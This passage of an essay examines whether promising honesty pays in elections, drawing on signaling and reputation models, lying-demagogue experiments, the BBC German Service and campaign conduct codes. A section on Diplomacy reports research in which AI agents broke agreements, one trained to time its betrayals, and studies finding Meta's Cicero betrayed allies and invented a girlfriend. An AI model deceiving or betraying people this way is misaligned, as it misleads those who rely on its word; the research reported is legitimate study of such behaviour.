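Two rival candidates, unlike the two hotels, usually have a reason to expose each other. But this works only if the rival knows the missing fact and can prove it, and if the voters who saw the misleading claim also see the reply. More importantly, the parties in these disclosure models can keep quiet or be vague, but they can't say anything false. The results therefore apply quite well to a misleading selection of truths, such as the Vance clip, since anyone with the full recording could show what he said next. They apply to a fabricated video only if voters can find out it is fake before they vote. They don't apply to a candidate's claims about what she intends to do, which nobody can check in time.

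### What the audience has to do

Taken together, the arguments that honesty helps in a single contest rely on several assumptions about the audience and the candidates:

- Voters expect some candidates to lie and have a rough idea of how many.
- They care enough about honesty, or about what the winner will really do, to accept a less popular promise.
- Some honest candidates hold views that differ from the most popular one. If they all held the popular view, liars could copy them perfectly.
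- Where the argument depends on disclosure, voters can check claims before they choose, and either draw the right conclusion from silence or hear from a rival who knows the facts.
- Voters who see through a lie count it against the liar.

Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report in *When liars are considered honest* that people in liberal democracies value honesty in politicians and rank it above "delivering the goods". But the paper also distinguishes between honesty as accuracy and honesty as sincerity. A voter who judges by sincerity may consider a candidate honest because he seems to mean what he says, even if it is false. A candidate who checks her facts and qualifies her claims could do worse with that voter than a confident one who is wrong.

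Some voters may not hold a lie against the liar, although the assumption that voters do looks like the safest one behind this view. Survey experiments can measure how large the penalty is.

### When a lie shows loyalty

Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, ask how voters can find a candidate authentic when they know he is lying. They distinguish lies about things only the speaker can know, such as his private conduct, from lies about public matters that anyone can see are false. A politician who lies about his private conduct wants people to believe him, but one who tells an obvious lie is openly breaking the rule against lying, and people who resent those who uphold that rule may like him for it.

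Hahl and colleagues tested this in two online experiments in 2017, with 424 participants in January and another 400 in April. Participants read about an invented student election in which the candidates disagreed over banning alcohol on campus. A fake personality test randomly gave each participant the same "type" as one of the candidates, so they would feel some connection to him.

Half the participants read something that would give one group of students a grievance. In the January experiment, they read that the student government's candidate had used his position to make useful connections and had ignored a student who needed help with financial aid. In the April experiment, they read that a new dean had sided with newcomers against the college's traditions. The other participants read that this candidate had helped the student, or that the dean respected the traditions.

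The candidate who opposed the ban then criticized research linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault, saying that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. In the version given to half the participants, this was true. The others had already learned that a journal had published the research, so they knew he was lying. In their version, he also accused the two professors behind the research of having "a radical feminist agenda". Participants rated how authentic he was from 1 to 7.

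| Participants of the candidate's own type | Truthful version | Lying version |
|---|---|---|
| January, with a grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| January, no grievance | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| April, with a grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| April, no grievance | 4.72 | 3.68 |

*Average ratings of authenticity in the experiments by Hahl and colleagues.*

Without a grievance, the lie lowered the candidate's authenticity rating by about a point, even among participants of his own type. With a grievance, it raised their rating of him by almost two points in January and half a point in April. Participants of the other type never found the liar more authentic than the truthful candidate. In January, Hahl and colleagues found the same pattern among men and women, and among Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton voters.

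In January, the aggrieved participants still rated the liar as less considerate than the truthful candidate (3.07 against 3.36). Zuckerman Sivan told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that aggrieved voters "pick up on his underlying message that the establishment is illegitimate".

The experiments have important limits. The lying candidate also insulted the professors, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lie. Participants rated authenticity and did not vote. But when Hahl and colleagues asked them how enthusiastically opponents of the ban would support the lying candidate, they expected him to do better where there was a grievance.

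Hahl and colleagues also surveyed 402 people eight days after the 2016 presidential election about Trump's claim that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming. Most of his voters in the sample accepted that it was false, and they were more likely than Clinton's voters to see it as a protest against the elite. About 62% of them rated him as highly authentic. However, the researchers had just told them that the claim was untrue, so the survey can't show how many had recognized that during the campaign.

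These findings are consistent with most of the reasoning in the signaling models, except that voters are looking for something different. In Kartik and McAfee's model, a candidate gains by saying something unpopular because it suggests that he isn't just trying to please voters. An obvious lie can gain support in a similar way. Such a lie offends the establishment, which would hurt a candidate who wanted its goodwill, so the lie signals loyalty to people who feel mistreated.

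Suppose a voter values loyalty to her group as much as she values honesty. A candidate tells an obvious lie, and she lowers her estimate of his honesty from 60% to zero. But if the lie also raises her estimate of his loyalty from 20% to 90%, he has gained 70 points and lost 60, so she likes him more. A voter without a grievance has less reason to care about loyalty, so the lie just makes her like him less.

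A candidate who commits to honesty gives up less here than it may seem. A lie that everyone sees through may deceive nobody in Sobel's sense, and these experiments did not test lies that voters fail to spot, which are the main thing an honest candidate gives up. She may also be able to show loyalty in other ways, such as turning down money or endorsements from people her voters distrust. Hahl and colleagues did not give their truthful candidate any such way to show loyalty.

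## How long a reputation for honesty can hold

Voters in the signaling models have no past record by which to judge candidates, and participants in the student-election experiments met their candidates only once. When contests repeat, someone who wins one by lying may lose later ones as a result, which is the usual reason for thinking that a promise of honesty can last without anyone enforcing it.

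### When a lie stops paying

Take a party that has been honest so far and is considering a single lie. It would gain g in the present contest. If the audience catches it, which happens with probability q, it loses r in every later contest. Weighted by the discount factor δ, those losses add up to

δr + δ²r + δ³r + … = δr/(1 − δ).

(Multiplying the series by δ removes its first term and leaves the rest, so the sum S satisfies S − δS = δr.) The party suffers this loss only with probability q, so on average a lie costs it q times that amount. It does at least as well by keeping its promise if

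g ≤ δqr/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms that contain δ tells us how patient the party has to be:

δ ≥ g/(g + qr).

Suppose g and r are both four points. If voters detect every deception, a lie gains the party four points now and loses it four in each later contest. The party should refrain if the later contests together count for at least as much as this one, which requires a δ of at least 0.5 (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on add up to 1). If voters detect only half of all deceptions, the average loss is two points per later contest, so the later contests have to count for twice as much as this one, and δ must be at least 0.67. If voters detect a quarter, the later contests have to count for four times as much, and δ must be at least 0.8.

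| Share of deceptions that voters detect (q) | Lowest δ if r is 4 points | Lowest δ if r is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*How patient a party must be to keep its promise when deceiving gains it 4 points. Invented figures.*

An organization that expects to last can meet most of these thresholds. A party that fights an election every four years and discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of about 0.81. A shop that sees its customers every week has a δ very close to 1. But a candidate with a 60% chance of ever running again cannot have a δ above 0.6, which is too low if voters detect only half of all deceptions.

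The r in the condition has to be the exposed party's net loss after it has responded as well as it can. With no reputation for honesty left to protect, it may lie in every later contest, and if those lies still work, they recover part of what it lost.

The condition also assumes that voters never forgive. If they forgive after two contests and detect every deception, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If they forgive that soon but detect only half of all deceptions, every party with a δ below 1 will lie.

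There is some reason to expect that a liar will be forgiven. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines a case where only one expert is available to give advice, and the listener threatens to ignore that adviser permanently if caught lying. Once the adviser has lied, both sides would rather return to honest advice than carry out the threat, so the adviser has little reason to fear it. Voters are in a better position because they can turn to another candidate, but this helps only if that candidate is more honest.

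### When the rival lies and does well

Suppose the rival has lied for years, everyone knows it, and he keeps winning. This suggests that voters don't punish liars. If they don't, r is zero, the threshold for δ is g/g = 1, and no party is patient enough to keep its promise.

However, the rival's success is evidence of how voters treat him, and they may treat his honest opponent differently, partly because the two may have different supporters. Voters who mind being lied to have probably left him already, and some of them now support her. He loses nothing by lying again because they are gone, but her first lie could drive all of them away. If they stay at home, she loses their votes. If they still vote for her because they think she is the less dishonest of the two, her r isn't much bigger than his.

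Voters may also judge a broken promise more harshly than a lie from someone who promised nothing. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a candidate who promised honesty is honest, and a 10% chance that her rival, who made no such promise, is. One proven lie takes either figure to zero, so she would lose 60 points of trust and he would lose 10.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) provides some theoretical support for this. In its model, a firm announces what it will do before customers decide how to respond. An honest firm always keeps its word, so a single breach proves that a firm is not honest. A patient firm can do very well from a reputation for honesty if customers are unsure what it can currently deliver. Even an honest firm will then sometimes announce something disappointing, so a modest announcement doesn't count heavily against it. The firm may do badly if customers know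 exactly what it can deliver. But the model assumes that customers treat a breach as conclusive, and real customers may be more lenient.

The rival may have a short horizon. A candidate in his last election can lie, win and retire before voters can punish him. His victory shows that g is large, but it is not evidence of what would happen to a party that has to face the same voters again.

If none of these reasons applies, the honest party has nothing to gain from keeping its promise except a clear conscience.

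### Reputations shared by a group

A party may also suffer from what other parties have done. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), people judge a stranger partly by his own record, which they see imperfectly, and partly by how members of his group usually behave. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat if they benefit from it.

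Suppose that out of 100 sellers, 30 are honest, 10 are cheats and 60 are opportunists, and that buyers learn about a seller's past cheating half the time. If the opportunists behave, 95 sellers appear to have a clean record (the 90 who did not cheat and five undetected cheats), so a seller with a clean record is 95% likely to deal honestly. If the opportunists cheat, 65 sellers appear to have a clean record (the 30 honest ones and 35 who cheated undetected), and the likelihood falls to 46%. Buyers who want to be at least 60% sure will therefore trust a clean record only if the opportunists behave.

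Both situations can last. Opportunists stay honest if the gain from cheating is less than the product of δ, the chance of discovery and the value of being trusted. But where nobody trusts a clean record, keeping one is worth nothing. In Tirole's words, the general suspicion "makes honesty a low-yield investment". A candidate who promises honesty to voters who think all politicians lie is in this position.

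One bad period can be enough to make buyers distrust a whole group of sellers. If everyone cheats once because the temptation is briefly enormous, those sellers have damaged records and go on cheating. Buyers can't tell newcomers from older sellers, so they distrust the newcomers too, who then see no point in being honest. Tirole shows that under some conditions the distrust outlives everyone who caused it, and that a crackdown lasting one period changes nothing. In a version where conditions vary at random, Levin (2009, *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*) similarly found that a group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions turn bad, but better conditions may not rescue a group with a poor one.

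The solution is for buyers to see each seller's record more clearly. If the buyers in the example learned about past cheating 90% of the time, only 37 sellers in the dishonest market would appear clean, and 30 of them (81%) would be honest. Buyers would then trust a clean record, and opportunists would have a reason to earn one. An honest party in a distrusted profession should therefore want voters to be able to check everything it says.

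### Building up trust in order to spend it

So far, reputation has mostly worked through punishment. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, distinguishes this from models in which a party's reputation is what others believe about its type. In those models, people stop trusting a liar because of what they have learned about him, so nobody needs to carry out a threat.

In Sobel's early model, *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, and can judge him only by what he does. A person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even someone with bad motives therefore has a reason to be reliable until he can gain more by exploiting the trust he has built.

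Under the condition for keeping a promise, a party for which δ is 0.8, q is 25% and r is four points expects to lose four points by lying, whatever the lie is about. It will be honest whenever a lie would gain it less than that, but will lie in a contest where lying would gain it ten points.

A record of honesty about small matters can mislead. Suppose voters think an adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who never lies, or an enemy, who lies about small matters one time in five. After ten accurate statements, they should be about 90% sure that he is a friend. If he is an enemy, this is the best time for him to tell a big lie, because voters trust him more than ever. If an enemy told the truth about every small matter, his record would look the same as a friend's. Voters learn most about a party's honesty from occasions when it could have gained a lot by lying.

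### What a patient party can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that may reassure an honest party worried that voters will never believe it, however well it behaves. The result concerns a long-lived player who would benefit from committing to some way of behaving. If others think there is any chance that the player really is committed to it, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as a binding commitment would bring.

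Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that a seller is committed to honesty. They trust her only if they think she is at least 50% likely to deal honestly, and everyone can see how she behaves. If she deals honestly when they distrust her, she does something they considered less than 50% likely, so by Bayes's rule they must more than double their estimate of the chance that she is committed. After six such periods, that estimate is above 64%, and they have to trust her. A seller who always deals honestly therefore faces at most six periods of distrust. If being trusted is worth 1 per period and being distrusted is worth 0, her average payoff is at least δ⁶, where δ is her discount factor. This minimum is only 0.53 when δ is 0.9 but 0.94 when δ is 0.99.

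The argument depends on skeptics seeing what the seller does. People who refuse to enter a shop never find out that it is honest, and Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs adjusting when others may be unable to tell different behaviors apart. A seller might also hide bad behavior. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can easily erase bad records, so a clean record proves little by itself. But a seller who keeps erasing records can't build up a long one. Honest sellers can therefore show their honesty by the length of their record, and they have more to lose as it grows.

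Complete honesty may not be the most profitable reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, discuss a game in which a reputation for always behaving well is worth 2 per period. A reputation for behaving well slightly more than half the time is worth almost 2.5, because that is just often enough for others to cooperate. A party that wanted only to profit from its reputation might aim to be honest about that often.

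### Why reputations fade

Voters often can't be sure whether a party has lied. Hostile newspapers may call an accurate claim false, and a false claim may go unnoticed. Cripps and colleagues show that when the evidence is noisy in this way, a party that would rather cheat cannot forever pass for one committed to honesty.

Suppose fact-checkers reject 10% of an honest party's claims and 30% of a deceiver's. If voters are 50% sure that a party is honest, one rejected claim lowers that to 25%. If they are 99% sure, it lowers it only to 97%, because they will mostly attribute the rejection to error. A party with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing from a single lapse, and is tempted to deceive once. But if it starts deceiving all the time, about 30 checks are enough to bring voters from 99% sure to 50%.

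A pretender can't solve this by behaving perfectly. If voters expected a pretender to be exactly as honest as a committed party, they couldn't use new evidence to tell the two apart, so they would stop reacting to it. The pretender would then have no reason to be honest.

This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because the two concern different periods. Fudenberg and Levine measure a patient party's payoff from the start, and it can be high because the party enjoys many years of trust before the decline. Cripps and colleagues study what happens in the end. Their result also applies only to parties that would cheat if they could. Voters' confidence in a party that really is committed to honesty rises on average, although bad luck with the fact-checkers can lower it for a time.

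Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing people's doubts about what a party is like. A change of leader might do this. Voters who don't know the new leader will pay closer attention to each claim, which makes every lapse more damaging.

### When wanting to look honest distorts advice

People who care about seeming trustworthy may say things they don't believe. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser wants the same thing as the person she advises, but he suspects she may be biased. One of the paper's examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favors better relations with Cuba but doesn't want to seem soft on communism.

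Suppose officials think the analyst is equally likely to be well-meaning or biased. A biased analyst always recommends better relations with Cuba. A well-meaning one recommends them when her evidence points that way, which is half the time, and her evidence is right 80% of the time. If she recommends better relations, officials' confidence that she is well-meaning falls from 50% to 33%, and it recovers only to 44% even if events then prove her right. If she recommends a hard line, their confidence rises to 100%.

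If she expects to give advice on many more important questions, she may therefore recommend the hard line whatever her evidence shows. Officials who realize this will learn nothing from her advice. Morris finds that if she cares enough about her future influence, her advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. She would be lying to protect her reputation, even though she wants a good one only so that she can give honest advice later.

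Concern for reputation still makes biased advisers slant their advice less and helps the listener find out who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. Reputation can also distort advice in the opposite direction. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take unpopular positions for the sake of their reputations.

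The damage can be worse when people are free to walk away. A mechanic who honestly recommends a new engine looks like one who recommends new engines to everybody. If she recommends cheap repairs instead to protect her name, customers who need an engine have no reason to visit her. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) show that this problem arises more generally when participation is optional and anything the long-lived player does to attract people might also be a sign that she is bad.

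A party that has promised honesty could be tempted to hide good news about its own record because the news sounds like propaganda, or to exaggerate its failures to seem candid. Either could leave voters with a false belief, so wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can give a party a reason to break its promise.

### The BBC's broadcasts to Germany

During the Second World War, the BBC's German Service, which began in 1938, competed with Nazi broadcasters who lied freely. Hugh Greene ran it from October 1940, when Germany was winning everywhere on land, until the end of the war. He later described its policy in a lecture reprinted in *The Third Floor Front* (1969). The service resolved "never to play down a disaster", so it would not give a minor success more prominence than a major defeat in the same bulletin.

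Greene explains that this was a calculation. He expected a long war in which Britain would eventually have victories to report, and he wanted Germans who had heard the BBC admit defeats to believe those reports. His δ was high. Like the people in Sobel's theory, the service built up trust to use later, but it planned to use it for true reports. Vike Plock, who studied the service's archives, adds in the University of Exeter's *BBC broadcast information about Britain's military setbacks to win hearts and minds* (2017) that the BBC expected admissions of defeat to make Britain look confident of winning. Some on the British side disapproved. According to the New Statesman, Noel Newsome, Greene's superior, said that the service's bitterest critics were people who objected to admitting Allied mistakes.

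Many Germans listened to the BBC, although doing so could send them to prison. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) cites a Gestapo estimate of about one million listeners for a Christmas program in 1941 and a BBC guess of 10 to 15 million by 1944. Plock warns that nobody can know the true number. Greene recalls a German naval court-martial that believed the BBC's account of a U-boat's sinking over the commander's. But Greene was describing his own work, and Germans may have turned to the BBC mainly because their side had begun to lose and their government was hiding it.

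A lapse in the service's honesty provides better evidence that honesty mattered. Seul (2015), in *'Plain, unvarnished news'?*, argues that British propaganda to Germany departed from its own principles of truth and objectivity during the Norwegian campaign of April 1940, before Greene took over. The German Service's credibility suffered a significant setback but recovered. This suggests that r was real but temporary, which deters deception less than the permanent loss in the condition above. However, this is a single episode, and the campaign was going badly, which may have hurt Britain's credibility anyway.

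To test whether the broadcasts affected behavior, Adena and colleagues compared German towns where distance and terrain made the BBC's signal stronger or weaker, and counted how many resistance cases from each reached the Nazi treason court in 1943 and 1944. Resistance was more common where people could hear the BBC and also experienced bombing. An increase of one standard deviation in the BBC's availability would have let the Allies bomb about 25% less for the same effect on resistance. The effect of radio alone was "rather limited". One explanation is that the bombing let Germans check who was telling the truth about the war. But resistance is not a direct measure of trust, since people could have believed the BBC without resisting. In occupied Italy, *War of the Waves* found that BBC radio helped to coordinate resistance but had no lasting effect on people's motivation to oppose the fascist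 regime.

Greene doubted that the broadcasts played a major part in Germany's collapse. He thought they could have done more if the Allies had not demanded unconditional surrender, which discouraged Germans who might have acted against Hitler. The honest side also benefited because the news eventually turned in its favor. A party whose news stays bad could build just as much trust without ever having a victory to report.

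Honesty also did not keep listeners away from the other side. William Joyce, known as Lord Haw-Haw, broadcast Nazi propaganda to Britain from Hamburg. The London Review of Books' *Auntie's War* notes that after the war people liked to think the British had listened to him only for amusement, but that evidence from the time suggests otherwise.

Britain also kept using deception. Alongside the BBC, it ran black propaganda, which disguises its source. One station, Soldatensender Calais, pretended to be run by German soldiers for their comrades. The BBC was not entirely honest either. According to Smithsonian Magazine, in 1940 its European Service helped warn German troops that the British would set fire to an oil slick in the English Channel if Germany invaded, although no such slick existed.

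Greene was skeptical about black propaganda. He called Soldatensender Calais technically brilliant, but doubted that anyone was fooled by its disguise for long, and wondered whether its jokes had raised German morale. The disguise still made listeners less likely to hold the station's lies against the BBC. Britain thus had one honest voice and several dishonest ones, which is much easier than giving up deception altogether. A candidate who told the truth herself while her allies circulated anonymous fakes would be breaking her promise to be honest, and voters who traced the fakes to her would have little reason to believe what she said herself.

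## The view that rivals must bind themselves together

A reputation for honesty may be worth too little to protect if a party has a short horizon or voters seldom find out about its lies. Some people conclude that such a party should promise honesty only if its rivals do the same. StubHub came to this position on ticket fees when it asked for a federal rule covering every seller. To make such an arrangement hold, either the honest party can threaten to start deceiving if its rival does, or both can agree on rules and let somebody else punish whoever breaks them.

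### When the threat to retaliate works

In the earlier example of two evenly matched candidates, with a four-point gain from deceiving, each could promise to be honest for as long as the other is, and to deceive in every later contest once the other has deceived.

A candidate who breaks this truce gains four points now. From then on both candidates deceive, and she wins 50% of the time, just as she would have if the truce had lasted. If she cares only about winning, the threat of mutual deception can't deter her, however patient she is, because it leaves only the voters worse off.

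For retaliation to work, mutual deception has to hurt the candidates too. It might do so if both have to spend heavily on fakes and rebuttals, or if volunteers give up in disgust. Suppose these things cost each side the equivalent of two points whenever both deceive. Breaking the truce then gains four points once and loses two in every later contest, so a candidate does at least as well by keeping it if

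4 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is at least two thirds. In general, if each side loses L points when both deceive, the condition is δ ≥ g/(g + L). This is the same as the condition for protecting a reputation, except that L replaces qr because the rival, not the voters, now punishes deception.

| Cost to each side when both deceive (L) | What each side is left with | Lowest δ that keeps the truce |
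|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 1 point | 49% | 0.80 |
| 2 points | 48% | 0.67 |
| 3 points | 47% | 0.57 |

*Invented figures, with a gain from deceiving of 4 points.*

The loss from deceiving can also be too large. If each deceiver loses five points, mutual deception would leave each side with the equivalent of 45%, which is worse than the 46% an honest candidate gets against a deceiver. The injured candidate would do better to stay honest, so her rival has no reason to believe her threat to deceive in return.

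Retaliation has one advantage over reputation, because campaigns watch each other closely and may notice a lie that voters miss. But campaigns also make mistakes. If one side wrongly blames the other for a stranger's fake video in 5% of contests, a truce has only a 60% chance of surviving ten contests (0.95¹⁰). The candidates could agree to stop retaliating after a while, but that weakens the threat. With L at two points, retaliation that lasts two contests deters nobody. Retaliation that lasts three works only if δ is at least 0.81, which a party that fights an election every four years may only just reach. Its voters would have to put up with mutual deception for three elections after every breach, whether real or mistakenly alleged.

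Real candidates do retaliate, though not always as a deterrent. Spicer (2013), in *When More Speech is Not Enough*, recalls that opponents of Senator Robert Taft falsely accused him in 1950 of having been against a higher minimum wage. Taft could easily have corrected the record, but he called his accusers communists instead. The legal scholar Jack Winsbro, who supplied the example, thinks that counterattacking usually works better than a correction. If he is right, a promise to retaliate in kind is easy to believe, but carrying it out gives voters a second attack to evaluate and leaves the first one uncorrected.

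A penalty imposed by an outsider can work even if the candidates are impatient. It only has to outweigh the gain from deceiving, after allowing for the chance of not being caught. If a judge catches half of all breaches, the penalty for a lie that gains four points must be worth more than eight. That would deter even a candidate in her last election, provided the penalty arrived before the vote or took away what she had won.

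### Agents that punish broken promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control a map of Europe. Before each turn they can agree to help or spare one another, but the rules don't make them keep their word. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses the game to study broken promises among AI agents. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, took agents that already played without talking and gave them a way to make agreements for the coming turn. In one version two agents could agree only on peace, while in the other they could agree on exact moves.

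Agents that made agreements and kept them beat agents that couldn't communicate, winning up to 2.49 times as often when they could agree on exact moves and up to 56% more often when they could agree only on peace. But they did badly against agents that made agreements and then ignored them when it suited them. The best of these deviators chose its moves assuming its partner would keep the agreement, and won two or three times as often as the honest agents.

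This result is weaker evidence than it looks that an honest party disarms itself, because the honest agents were also gullible. They treated every agreement as binding and kept making deals with players that had just cheated them. Kramár and colleagues then tried agents that kept their own promises but refused all further deals with anyone who had broken one. Against these agents, the deviators' advantage shrank considerably, and in some line-ups the honest agents did better than the deviators. So a good part of the first group's losses came from trusting cheats, which a promise of honesty does not require.

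Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe this kind of shunning as a mild reaction. The team also built sanctioning agents, which spent the rest of the game trying to hurt a player that had cheated them. Such an agent chose the moves that maximized

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the cheat's chance, and α is how much it cares about punishment (the team set α to 1). When sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did. The sanctioning agents never broke an agreement themselves, so it is possible to punish deceivers without deceiving anybody.

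However, this kind of punishment needs more than two players. In a two-candidate race, Vⱼ is 1 − Vᵢ, so the expression becomes (1 + α)Vᵢ − α, and whatever maximizes Vᵢ maximizes that too. Punishing the rival means trying to win, which the candidate was already doing. In a system with many parties, a party can also withhold other things from a rival, such as a place in a coalition.

The team then trained a deviator to choose when to break agreements with six sanctioning agents. It learned to do so only when the immediate gain was large and the others had little power left to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. In the peace version, it cheated on average around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated, but it cheated in so few that it won only 1.7% more often overall than a sanctioning agent. If every game had exactly one winner,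 their win rates would be about 14.5% and 14.3%.

Elections have the same weakness. *Gutter Politics and the First Amendment* (1972), a law review note, describes a hypothetical race for alderman in which the challenger's workers hand out a circular on election day falsely announcing that the incumbent has just been indicted for tax fraud. The challenger wins by 17 votes out of 6,000. The incumbent has no time to answer or retaliate before the vote, so the only deterrent is the threat of what he might do in the next election.

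Sanctioning a cheat also distracts an agent from winning, so each agent would rather leave the job to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite in one, and suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents might help. More importantly for elections, the players in Diplomacy deceive each other, and there is no audience. The experiments tested whether rivals can be made to keep a pact among themselves, but two parties could keep such a pact perfectly and mislead voters together.

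Later work on Diplomacy has mostly looked at Cicero, a Meta agent released in 2022 that negotiates with people in ordinary English. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that it broke deals, betrayed allies once they were no longer useful, and invented a girlfriend when a player asked where it had been. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and attributed its success more to strategy than to communication. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), though, quotes an expert player, Zijlstra, who saw a good strategic reason for Cicero to avoid lying. These studies describe how one agent behaved among humans and did not vary how the other players responded to a breach, so the 2022 experiments are still the more direct evidence on retaliation.

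### Codes of conduct since 1954

In 1954 a private, nonpartisan group called the Fair Campaign Practices Committee began asking American candidates to sign a code that condemned smears and dishonest practices. The committee generally didn't rule on complaints. Instead, it asked the accused candidate for a reply and published both sides, so the only penalty for breaking the code was usually bad publicity.

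California's election law contains a similar code. Officials give it to candidates when they file to run, and signing is voluntary. Those who sign promise to "immediately and publicly repudiate" support from anyone who uses the condemned tactics on their behalf. This is a sensible way to deal with anonymous supporters, because a candidate can disown a fake without finding out who made it. But the code provides no one to judge violations and no penalty for them. The Institute for Local Government's *Codes of Campaign Conduct* says that what the code covers is fine but doesn't reflect how campaigns now undermine public trust, and offers an updated pledge.

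American codes are voluntary partly because the courts have left little alternative. Spicer lists Minnesota and Washington laws against false campaign statements that courts struck down, and argues for a campaign ethics council that would deter lying without fines or prison. Judicial elections are an exception because state supreme courts can discipline judges for what they do as candidates. Florida's supreme court removed one judge from office for campaign misconduct.

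Outside the United States, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, has promoted codes of conduct for decades. Its policy brief *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* treats them as soft law, meaning rules without legal force, and recommends them for online campaigning in Europe as a way to rebuild trust without restricting free expression.

South Africa's code is legally binding. Under the Electoral Act of 1998, a party has to accept the code in order to run. The code forbids false allegations about rivals, and the Electoral Court can fine a party, cancel votes it has won or strike it off the register. India's Model Code of Conduct, which began in Kerala in 1960, tells parties to avoid criticism based on "unverified allegations or distortion". The Election Commission applies it to all parties without requiring them to sign it before each election. Although the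 code is not a statute, the commission can censure politicians or stop them campaigning for a few days. It used these powers in 2019 against several prominent politicians, including Yogi Adityanath and Mayawati, but for appeals to religion, not for deception.

In December 2024, six German parties agreed on campaign rules for the federal election two months later. The text, the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), is unusually specific about deception. The parties promised not to use deliberately false factual claims designed to bring a party or policy into contempt, even if somebody else had made them up, and to help correct such claims. They also agreed not to use reporting that had proved wrong, and not to conceal their identity with fake accounts or other parties' logos. They would label AI-generated images, video and sound unmistakably, and would not use deepfakes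 to make competitors appear to say things they hadn't said.

That covers fabricated footage and disguises like factcheckUK. It doesn't clearly cover a misleading selection of truths, such as the clip of Vance, or a party's lies about its own record, which don't bring anyone into contempt. The agreement names no judge or penalty. A party that thought another had broken the rules was to raise the matter through the party managers, who would sort it out between them.

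| Code | Who is bound | Who judges | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Campaign Practices Committee, from 1954 | Candidates who sign | Mostly the public | Bad publicity |
| California's voluntary code | Candidates who sign | Nobody | Nothing under the code |
| South Africa | Every party that runs | Electoral Court | Fines, lost votes or deregistration |
| India | All parties and candidates | Election Commission | Censure or a short campaign ban |
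| Germany, 2025 election | Six parties that signed | The parties' own managers | Nothing specified |

Only South Africa's code carries a penalty comparable to the eight-point one in the example above. The American and German codes leave punishment to voters or to the signers' own sense of shame. Voters who don't mind a lie may not mind a broken code either.

### Whether signing improves campaigns

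In *Data and Methodology*, the political scientists Maisel, West and Clifton (2009) explain how they evaluated efforts to improve American campaigns. In July 2001 they chose House and Senate seats that looked likely to be competitive in November 2002. Choosing this early kept them from favoring races that turned out especially clean or dirty. They also surveyed campaign consultants and compared races with and without particular reforms: conduct codes, debates or issue forums, and training schools for candidates.

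Their chapter *Impact on Campaign Conduct* concludes that these reforms are not strongly related to how campaigns are conducted. Conduct codes were associated with some good features of campaigns, but not consistently.

This is disappointing for supporters of codes, because the comparison should, if anything, have favored codes. Candidates who already meant to behave well are presumably more willing to sign, so signers would look better even if signing changed nothing. The study isn't enough to dismiss codes altogether, however. People may ask for a code precisely when they expect a nasty race, which would hide some of its benefit. The consultants were also describing campaigns in their own line of work, so their answers are only a rough measure of how honest those campaigns were. Finally, the study provides little evidence about court-enforced codes, since American candidates for Congress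 don't face them.

### Rivals and supporters who do not sign

A code binds only those who accept it. The German far-right party AfD took no part in the 2024 agreement, and the left-wing populist BSW refused to sign, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024). Together they won about a quarter of the vote. The AfD could hardly have joined, because the agreement's introduction rules out any cooperation with the party. The six signers committed to one another, but each had in effect made a unilateral promise of honesty toward the AfD and the BSW.

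Parties in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein have since made a similar pact for their election on 18 April 2027. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Schleswig-Holstein's *CDU, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, SPD, FDP und SSW vereinbaren Fairnessabkommen* (2026) announced that all five parties in the state parliament had accepted ten principles, including responsible use of AI. Sybilla Nitsch, who leads the SSW, a party for the Danish and Frisian minorities, said she would welcome more "democratic" competitors. That could include small parties, but presumably not the AfD, which has no seats in the state parliament.

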